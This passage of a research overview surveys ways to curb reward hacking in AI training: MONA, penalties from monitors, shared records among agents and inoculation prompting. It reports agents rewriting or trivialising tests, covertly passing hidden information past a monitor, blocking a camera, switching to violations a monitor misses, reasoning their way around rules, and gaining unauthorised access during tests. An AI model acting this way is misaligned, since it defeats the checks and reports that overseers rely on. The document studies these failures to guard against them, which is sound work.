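Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose cutting this link with MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method developed at Google DeepMind. The optimisation is myopic because training credits an action only with the reward for that step. Part of that reward is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will prove later. The overseer can be a person, a team or another AI model. RLHF already works much like this when raters judge single chatbot answers, and MONA extends the idea to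 agents that take many steps.

### Two ways to credit an action

At step $i$, the two kinds of training favour the action with the highest expected value of

$$\underbrace{r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots}_{\text{ordinary training}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{r^I_i + r^A_i}_{\text{MONA}}$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests in its first step and a program in its second. Writing the tests earns no immediate reward, and the reward for the program is the fraction of the tests it passes. The agent expects the program to pass 60% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. An overseer who reads the tests rates the usefulness of the thorough ones at 0.8 and the trivial ones at 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the first step gets the following credit.

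| First step | Overseer's forecast | Expected reward for the program | Credit, ordinary training | Credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Write trivial tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Trivial tests lead to more reward than thorough ones under ordinary training but not under MONA. The ordinary agent would still choose trivial tests if it received the overseer's forecast as an extra reward, because the totals would be 1.5 for trivial tests and 1.4 for thorough ones.

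The overseer only has to find thorough tests more useful than trivial ones, and doesn't have to realise that trivial tests prepare a hack. This is MONA's main strength, because most other repairs to a reward require somebody to notice the bad behaviour first. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that the method assumes single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that hacks that fit into one step are usually less dangerous.

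Farquhar and colleagues also checked the agent's incentives with a causal influence diagram. Under MONA, no path leads from an action through later states to the reward that training counts for that action, so the agent has no incentive to control those states. A path through the overseer's approval remains, so the agent can still gain by making the overseer overrate its current action.

MONA agents can also outperform their overseers. Suppose the approval equals the total reward an expert would collect from the next state onward. The MONA agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The expert's own choice is among the options, so the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert's. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, MONA's policy is optimal too. But it is optimal only for the reward as written, so an overseer who perfectly forecast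 a flawed reward would approve of actions that exploit the flaw.

### Three experiments

The first experiment resembled the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The two kinds of training differed only in whether the program's score counted towards the reward for writing the tests. The model already coded well, so the researchers told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

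After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, the test used an already-sorted list, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each kind, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents scored higher on tests that neither kind had seen.

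A scorer that checks only correctness should give the repeated test full marks, so it isn't obvious why MONA agents avoided it. Filan (2025), in *43*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about this. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave comprehensive tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a scorer that didn't favour comprehensive tests. With such a scorer, MONA would push the agent neither towards trivial tests nor away from them, and Filan pointed out that trivial tests are the easiest to write. The result therefore depends partly on the scorer favouring comprehensive tests, though a human overseer would probably favour them too.

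The second experiment concerned hidden information. An agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

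The ordinary agents scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor, so they must have passed the information on covertly. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their performance.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary agent still hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, a model can hide its reasons even when no monitor penalises it for stating them.

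The third experiment used a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. The second box earns as many points as the agent would lose in 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera always increases the agent's total reward if it has time to push both boxes in.

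Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The agent learned to block the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA. When they added random noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent often failed at the task.

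Another test started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior, so it does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack. But in all these tests, the forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which a real overseer would rarely have.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce a multi-step hack either. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win cheaply. Under ordinary training, they tried several ways of colluding, then settled into normal competition, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues reported this result as inconclusive.

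### A learned overseer

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal forecasts in the camera world with learned ones. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack, and Heath used the difference between their estimates as the approval. The first two rows of the table come from data the MONA team released, and the third comes from Heath's best run.

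| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer prevented hacking, but the agent rarely did anything useful. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Training was also very short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. More training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the overseer was safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything.

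### Where the approval comes from

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately broke this rule in the loan task. They had an untrained copy of the model make the decision and used the copy's score as the approval for the rewritten text. The agent learned to pass nationality covertly to the copy, and the hack returned despite the myopic training.

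They rank the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Overseer forecasts how useful the action will be to the agent | Excludes plans the overseer can't see the point of |
| Prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
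| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| Agent finishes the task in the real world | Same incentives as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right choice in most cases.

Even an honest human forecast can make the reward depend on outcomes again. Filan raised an objection from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, in which an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it will sell as propaganda for AI. Filan observed that there is no danger if the overseer doesn't foresee the high reward, or sees that it will come from something bad. The danger arises when the overseer foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. This could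 happen when an agent hands its task to a company or another program whose methods nobody can predict.

Lindner agreed that such cases would defeat MONA and that prediction markets could produce them. He thought they would be uncommon with human overseers, because people who can forecast an outcome well usually have some idea of how it comes about. That seems less likely to hold when the agent delegates to other AI agents.

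### Hacks within one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as flattering a user in one answer. In the test-writing experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned its expected result. A penalty for long programs reduced the reward for doing this, but that penalty is not part of MONA.

Developers can choose smaller steps, so that each one is easier to judge and can do less damage. They can also let training look a few steps ahead before relying on approval, which usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more room to hack. This pattern does not always hold. In a three-step problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent trained to look one step ahead earns 91 points, while one trained to look two steps ahead loses 91. An agent can also take the first step of a hack by accident if that step looks best to the overseer,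 and MONA does not guarantee against this.

### The price of foreseeable plans

An agent trained with MONA misses out on plans that work for reasons its overseer can't see. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent would have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because the commentators began to see the point of the move after it was played. To measure the loss, Filan suggested training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as the approval and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

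Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns somewhat as human brains do, expects a much greater loss of capability. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he agrees that the method solves the narrow problem it addresses, but argues that an overseer who checks one step lacks the knowledge the agent has built up over a whole project. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier how hot its factory gets when it tempers the steel for its bolts. To reward that question properly, the overseer must recognise it as the helpful one among perhaps a million similar questions.

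Steps that gather information are even harder to judge. If the agent asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the overseer can't tell whether it is really unsure. Training therefore rewards requests that look informative to the overseer, whether or not they would teach the agent anything. Byrnes doubts that a powerful AI trained this way could achieve anything significant, but says the argument may not apply to language models.

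A commenter on the blog post worried that the agent would learn to impress its judges and become useless at real tasks. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied with the example of booking a restaurant. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book". The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which should prevent many such mistakes.

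Nobody has measured how much MONA reduces performance on realistic long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and patch reward hacking. That advice is harder to defend since the ExploitGym escape, which took many coordinated steps.

### Byrnes's argument about scheming

Byrnes objects more broadly to nearly all reward-based training. Most reward functions depend only on what an AI does and what happens in the world, not on what the AI is thinking. Byrnes calls these reward functions "behaviourist" and argues that they eventually lead to scheming, in which an AI appears cooperative while it looks for a chance to act against its developers.

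No overseer catches every violation, and punishing an AI for lying gives the same reward signal as punishing it for getting caught. An AI that sometimes lies undetected therefore gets inconsistent support for the rule "don't lie" and consistent support for "don't lie unless you can get away with it". On this argument, training should favour the second rule. Byrnes thinks honeypots don't help because they teach the AI to recognise traps. Similarly, a prisoner whom the guards have caught escaping several times will still leave if a riot opens the gates. A capable AI with the same attitude might secretly copy itself onto the internet, since a free copy with money and computing power would be useful for almost any goal.

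MONA's reward is behaviourist too. Byrnes accepts that MONA should discourage such plans, because they don't help with the next step. He rejects it mainly because of the trade-off it requires. A secondary worry is that an AI trained only on short-term rewards may develop long-term goals anyway.

Shah replied that a limited horizon already protects ordinary training to some extent. Each reward covers actions over some bounded time $T$, which is short at present, so training favours secret power-seeking only if it increases reward within $T$. Shah added that the worry about accidental long-term goals is a reason to think "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed".

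Byrnes accepted the second point and moved that worry to a footnote. He rejected the first for AIs that plan with their own model of the world, which are the kind the argument mainly concerns. Such an AI could judge a plan by its imagined consequences, however far off, so its plans could extend beyond $T$. Byrnes's ten-year-old, for example, has a thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expected $T$ itself to grow to a year or even ten, because many valuable tasks depend on long memory and are hard to split into short pieces.

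The example of the child shows that plans can reach further than past rewards, but it doesn't show that next-step approval would produce such plans in a language model. Byrnes extends the argument to future language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating human text. How much of a given model's competence comes from reinforcement learning probably matters more here than the length of $T$.

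Byrnes's earlier essay describes how long-term goals could form under MONA. To predict what an overseer will approve, an agent has to predict the consequences the overseer has in mind. It may come to want some of those consequences for their own sake. As long as wanting them also helps it win approval, training strengthens the desire. Training would weaken the desire only after the agent gave up immediate approval for something it wanted later, and a capable agent might first do that when it was too late to correct it.

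## Penalising violations that a monitor detects

Byrnes objects that punishing an AI for lying amounts to punishing it for getting caught. The objection applies to a common way of training agents, in which developers reward an agent for finishing its task and subtract points when a monitor catches it breaking a rule. The monitor may be a person, a program that looks for forbidden commands, or another language model that reads the agent's work. This is meant to prevent any violation that developers can name and the monitor can recognise, such as editing test files or attacking computers outside an exercise.

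*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, Bengio and Metger, 2026) analyses the incentives created by penalising detected violations. It starts from the attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI model acted against safety instructions that it appeared to understand. The paper argues that this happened because breaking the rules can earn more reward than following them, even after the penalties.

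### When a violation pays

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task. It succeeds 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. The monitor catches a share $d$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, and each alarm costs the agent 2 points. The expected rewards are

$$\text{within the rules: } 0.4 - 2f \qquad\qquad \text{outside the rules: } 0.9 - 2d$$

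More generally, if a violation brings an extra task reward of $\Delta$ and the penalty is $P$, the violation pays when

$$\Delta > (d - f)\,P$$

Here $\Delta$ is 0.5. With no false alarms, breaking the rules and following them earn the same on average when the monitor catches 25% of violations. Following the rules earns 0.4 points, while breaking them earns an average of 0.5 if the monitor catches 20% of violations and 0.3 if it catches 30%.

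| Penalty | False alarms | Break-even detection rate | Expected reward within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0% | 1% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | −0.10 |

Developers can deter violations by increasing the penalty, which lowers the break-even detection rate, or by improving the monitor, which raises the actual rate. False alarms make deterrence harder because they penalise honest agents too. A false-alarm rate of 10% raises the break-even rate by 10 percentage points. If the monitor flags honest work as often as violations, no penalty is large enough to deter violations. In the last row, honest work has a negative expected reward, so an agent that can refuse the task without triggering an alarm does best by refusing.

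The difficulty of the task matters as much as the monitor. If the agent succeeded 85% of the time within the rules, breaking them would add only 0.05 points, and at a penalty of 2, a monitor that caught 2.5% of violations would be enough. If the agent couldn't do the task within the rules, the monitor would have to catch 45% of violations at the same penalty.

Some developers respond to a detected violation only by cancelling the task reward. An agent facing an impossible task then loses nothing by committing a violation, because an honest attempt also earns 0, and it gains on average unless detection is certain. The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, find this weakness in the OpenAI evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved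 by any OpenAI model. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification.

One fix is to reward the agent for stopping. Suppose it gets 0.3 points for reporting that it can't finish, and a violation would succeed 90% of the time. If the only punishment for a detected violation is that its reward is cancelled, the agent does better by violating than by stopping only when the monitor catches fewer than two thirds of violations. But the agent also does better by stopping whenever its honest chance of success is below 30%, so it would abandon some tasks that it could have completed.

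### What penalties do well

Penalties are easy to implement. Developers need only a monitor and a number to subtract from the reward, and they don't have to change how the agent plans or calculate what it could have done instead. They can also replace the monitor when a better one becomes available. If the monitor reliably detects some kind of violation and raises few false alarms, a moderate penalty makes that violation less rewarding than complying, and training should remove it.

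Strict checks can also increase the amount of honest work. *OPAL* (2026) describes coding agents that optimise libraries of computer-checked mathematical proofs. When the system enforced all its rules, it accepted 26 of 30 results, and all 26 were genuine. Without the rules, it accepted 27, but 13 were fabricated. In one case, an agent replaced a proof with a placeholder, which made the file very quick to check because it no longer proved anything.

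Full enforcement eliminates fabricated results by definition, since the same rules determine what counts as fabricated. The rise from 14 genuine results to 26 is more informative, but it is indirect evidence about penalties because the system only rejected bad work and did not train the agents with penalties.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties during training. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. To see how a monitor's accuracy matters in the simplest case, they simulated monitors by flipping some of the correct labels at random.

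With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, hacking had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. The break-even formula explains these figures. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and it solved about 35% of problems. A penalty of 3 reproduces both numbers:

$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{solve: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

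On the same assumptions, a monitor that was right 70% of the time would give hacking an expected value of 1.4 and solving an expected value of 0.65. Even with the 90% monitor, the two values would be equal if the model could solve only 20% of the problems. The trained models' performance was consistent with the expected value of hacking. Training on easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor.

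### A detection rate that training can change

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but it depends partly on what the agent does. Under this rule, the agent scores highest by committing a violation that the monitor misses. In the first example, this earns 0.9 points, more than twice the reward for following the rules, and raising the penalty from 2 to 50 doesn't reduce this score. Training against a monitor can therefore lead the agent to replace violations that the monitor detects with ones it misses.

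Wong and colleagues found that real monitors did worse than simulated ones. One real monitor was a language model acting as a judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. When the researchers simply subtracted points for each alarm, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors with the same or lower accuracy did at least as well. A real monitor's mistakes have patterns that training can exploit, whereas a simulated monitor's mistakes are random. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work during training.

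The formula also leaves out a trade-off in the size of the penalty. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed hacking better, but they were more likely to train the model to defeat the monitor. Better designs did help in two other settings, one where the model could agree with patients' mistaken self-diagnoses and one where it could invent facts for biographies. Some brought hacking back down to its level before training. The experiments used one small model that did not reason before answering, so they don't show how a larger model would respond.

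Gans and Holden apply the economics of law enforcement to the problem, where the classic result is that severe fines can replace frequent inspections. This works only up to a point with people, who can't pay more than they own, but a developer can set an AI agent's penalty as high as it likes. Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out beforehand which cases will be checked, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task reward.

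If an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no penalty or rate of auditing will deter every type of agent. Developers then have to protect the evidence, increase what the agent loses by erasing it, or reduce what it gains from the violation. More auditing deters some agents, but those that still break the rules have more reason to hide their violations, so the share of them that auditors catch can fall.

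Expecting a check can itself lead agents to cause harm. Many of the OpenAI agents had already obtained their answers by unauthorised means, but kept attacking other systems because they expected the evaluation to check how they had got the answers, which OpenAI's grader did not do. According to Gans and Holden, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden blame the small penalty and the choice of a grader in advance, which made it worthwhile for agents to learn how the grader worked.

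Baum and colleagues conclude that under the current approach, more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at avoiding detection. They accept that better monitors help, but think developers may be unable to tolerate even one loss in the resulting contest. They argue that a safe method should make an agent safer the more developers train it. We can't determine from incentives alone how often training will lead an agent to a violation that the monitor misses, but the results with real monitors suggest that it can happen even with a small model.

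### Rules as obstacles

A safety rule also gives an agent information about what its developers want. A rule against attacking computers outside an exercise suggests that the developers would object to other damage outside it, including kinds they forgot to mention. Baum contrasts this reading with an "instrumental" one, in which the rule is just an obstacle to get around. When violations earn more reward than compliance, even after penalties, training can favour the instrumental reading. An agent that has learned to read the rule this way has no reason to extend it to cases that the monitor doesn't cover.

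Separate alignment training may not correct this. If an agent can tell alignment training from training on tasks, it can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. It might then explain a rule well when asked and still break it during a cyberattack.

Baum's analysis also covers motivated reasoning, which bends the evidence towards a conclusion the reasoner wants. This can happen even if the reward doesn't score the reasoning, because training reinforces the text that led to a rewarded action, and that text may include a bad argument that the rule didn't apply.

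Current agents produce such arguments. In one example from *Trilemma* (2026), which studies conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, two workers have privately refused to work with a colleague. The agent considers making a false statement that would keep their secret. In its reasoning, it acknowledges that the statement is false, then concludes that "it's not a lie".

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found similar excuses among coding agents whose tests contradicted their written instructions. Some agents called the tests "the source of truth", and others decided that the ban on cheating was meant for normal cases. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of the relevant runs overall. When the researchers added one sentence stating which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and the agent reported the conflict in 279 of them.

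Neither study traces these arguments to penalties in training. In the second, the agent stopped cheating after one sentence, which it probably would not have done if it treated every rule as an obstacle. At least some of the arguments seem to have a simpler cause, real ambiguity in the instructions, which developers can remove with almost no effort.

### A judge compared with other training methods

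*From Rebound to Remedy* compares a judge's penalty with other ways to stop models from rewriting their tests. It trained two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. Both models tried to rewrite the tests early on, failed, and went back to solving problems honestly. They solved too few to earn much reward, and soon returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully.

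Phi-4-mini did not relapse when the researchers gave it easier problems, though Llama did. Limiting the number of correct answers that counted towards training made both models relapse sooner. As in the break-even formula, the attraction of cheating depended on how much reward the models got for honest work.

The judge was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was prompted with a general question about whether an answer appeared to exploit the evaluator. The other methods used a "shortcut direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity. The researchers found it by comparing pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether they described taking a shortcut. One method removed this pattern as the model wrote. The other, Advantage Modification, lowered the reward of answers in which the pattern was unusually strong, either by subtracting from it or by multiplying it by a smaller factor.

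The table shows how often each trained model rewrote the tests when it could, and the share of problems it solved when it couldn't.

| Training | Phi: hacked | Phi: solved | Llama: hacked | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Pattern removed during writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Judge's penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, subtracting | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
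| Advantage Modification, multiplying | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The judge's penalty came second for both models. With no loophole in training, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of problems and Llama 6.8%. Relative to those baselines, the penalty recovered about half of the ability the models had lost to hacking. Adding the judge to training without the loophole changed the solve rates by only 0.2 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 0.1 for Llama.

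*From Rebound to Remedy* says the judge did worse because it acts only when the model is used, not during training. That doesn't fit the experiment, which applied the judge's penalty during training. The multiplying version of Advantage Modification may have detected hacking better, or reduced the reward by a more suitable amount. Its own penalty needed tuning, since raising the weight from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hacking from 84.0% to 24.9%, and larger weights brought little further improvement.

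Advantage Modification still penalises what a monitor detects, but the monitor reads the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The researchers checked that the shortcut direction stayed almost the same during both ordinary training and training with the loophole. They did not report this check for models trained against the direction itself, when the direction would be most likely to change. Even in the best result, Phi-4-mini hacked in a quarter of cases, which is far too often for the method to be the only safeguard.

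Some methods do not use a monitor. Inoculation prompting, which the comparison did not include, tells a model during training that the hack is allowed. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts how training can change the model. The method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its weights move, then allows reinforcement learning to move the weights only in those directions. On maths problems with a loophole, a 3-billion-parameter model kept a true score of 0.51 to 0.53 after two passes through the data, while ordinary training ended at 0.00. The method needs clean examples, and too tight a restriction could prevent the model from learning new skills.

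### When other agents see the violation

A penalty is meant to affect the agent that broke the rule, but teammates may see the violation and copy it, even if a monitor catches every cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions the system had accepted.

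The share of agents that cheated rose from 4% when the record contained only honest work to 94% when it contained an accepted cheat. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that saw these cheats cheated anyway. Reversing an acceptance afterwards was even less effective. A note that an audit had overturned the decision lowered copying only from 96% to 68%.

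The reviewer detected cheats almost perfectly, so a weak monitor doesn't explain this failure. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still copy the code. Removing rejected code from the shared record might help, though agents would then lose a chance to learn from one another's honest mistakes.

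The experiments used released models with fixed weights, and a rejection was only a label, so they don't show what would happen if training penalised the copying. The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In some conditions, warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more than rejection did. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. Warnings were less effective when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

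## Telling a model that reward hacking is allowed in training

The accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments may have accidentally given other agents permission to cheat. In inoculation prompting, developers give that permission deliberately. During training, they tell the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this setting, or even ask it to do so. They remove this instruction before release. The reward doesn't change, so a hack earns as much as before.

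The technique therefore targets how hacking generalises. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes might learn that it is the kind of system that cheats, and go on to deceive people or sabotage work unrelated to tests. Giving the model permission is meant to prevent this by making the cheating a case of following instructions.

### How permission could limit what a model learns

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that training changes a model less if the prompt already makes the behaviour unsurprising. A toy calculation illustrates this. Suppose a model hacks in 5% of attempts under an ordinary prompt and in 90% when the prompt permits it, and training raises the rate to 99% in both cases. On the scale of log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, the changes are

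$$\underbrace{\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \log\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 7.5}_{\text{ordinary prompt}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.4}_{\text{with permission}}$$

If the whole change carried over to ordinary prompts, the first model would hack in 99% of attempts after release and the second in about 37%. If the second model learned to hack only with permission, its hacking rate would stay near 5%. If the permission had no effect on the model before training, it would make no difference afterwards.

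The reward doesn't favour the intended policy, "hack when someone allows it", over "hack whenever it pays", because every training prompt contains the permission and both policies get the same reward. The same problem arose with the two reporters for the diamond vault, which also differed only in cases that training never covered. Inoculation prompting therefore relies on the model's prior understanding of instructions to determine which policy it learns.

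The main strength of this technique is that an agent gains nothing by hiding its hacks, because no monitor affects its reward. The technique can work on hacks that no monitor would catch, as long as the developers can describe them in advance.

### The first experiments

Two teams introduced the method under the same name in October 2025, after finding that they were testing the same idea. Both used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. Some of the examples contained hacks, but the training used no reward that the model could hack.

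Tan's team began with a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals.

They then turned to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. They trained models on examples of insecure code, reward hacking or merely strange tastes in art and music, and each set led to some malicious answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated those answers, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, when prompted without that line. The narrow behaviour may have survived because the instruction described malice in general.

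*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) targeted the narrow behaviour itself in four settings. It also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the behaviour before training, and how well that predicted the instruction's success as an inoculation.

| Unwanted behaviour in the examples | Result of the added instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | More correct programs and less hacking | 0.57 |
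| Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy | 0.90 |
| Agreeing with the user's answer to a maths problem | Most instructions that called the user correct reduced false agreement | 0.57 |
| Abusive replies on Reddit | Four of five instructions reduced harassment | 0.69 |

In the coding setting, every training example contained a hack, but with two of the four instructions, Qwen-2-7B wrote correct programs more often after training than before. It probably learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples without learning to hack.

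Adding a sentence to a prompt takes little effort, and when Wichers and colleagues added the instructions to clean data, they found no significant loss of performance on the tasks. However, the Reddit model became worse at following instructions in general.

### Anthropic's study of production training

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's training environments. According to The Decoder, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imagined bad actors. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that reward hacking can generalise to deception and the sabotage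 of research.

CyberScoop quotes its conclusion that models which learn to hack "may develop reward-related goals and pursue them in other situations". That would connect the broader misbehaviour to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. Because the experiment used hints, the result shows what can happen once a model has learned to hack, but not how often ordinary training teaches a model to do so.

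*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting, which tells the model that hacking is allowed, substantially reduced the broader misbehaviour in Anthropic's study. Banning hacking seems to have had the opposite effect, as The Decoder reports that strict prompts against it made models more likely to sabotage and lie. This fits the idea behind inoculation, since a model rewarded for hacking despite a ban also learns to disobey. Later training on human feedback only partly fixed the misbehaviour, which persisted in some contexts.

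It is less clear how much of the misbehaviour of released models comes from reward hacking in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributes them to failures of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem resembles what inoculation is meant to prevent, but Anthropic says its research into how such misalignment arises is still early.

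### Hacking that continues

Ward and colleagues tested the method in reinforcement learning, which neither of the papers that introduced it had done. They used an arithmetic game in which Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both its answer and the function that checked the answer, so it could replace the check with one that always passed, remove the rule against using a number twice, or substitute an easier problem. A monitor detected only the first of these.

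With a penalty for detected hacks, the model stopped replacing the check and instead removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that hacking had stopped. Inoculation prompting, which did not use the monitor during training, reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In a second version of the game, where only half of the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting tied for the best result among the methods tested. Ward and colleagues reported the strongest of several instructions they had tried, so a developer who tries only one might do worse.

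There is therefore direct evidence for continued hacking as a failure mode. It's less certain that permission leads to more hacking than ordinary training does. It probably does early in training, because a model with permission tries more hacks, so training reinforces more of them. If every attempt became a hack, the model would get no practice at honest work. A variant called recontextualisation should reduce this risk. The model answers under the ordinary prompt, and training then updates it as if the prompt had given permission.

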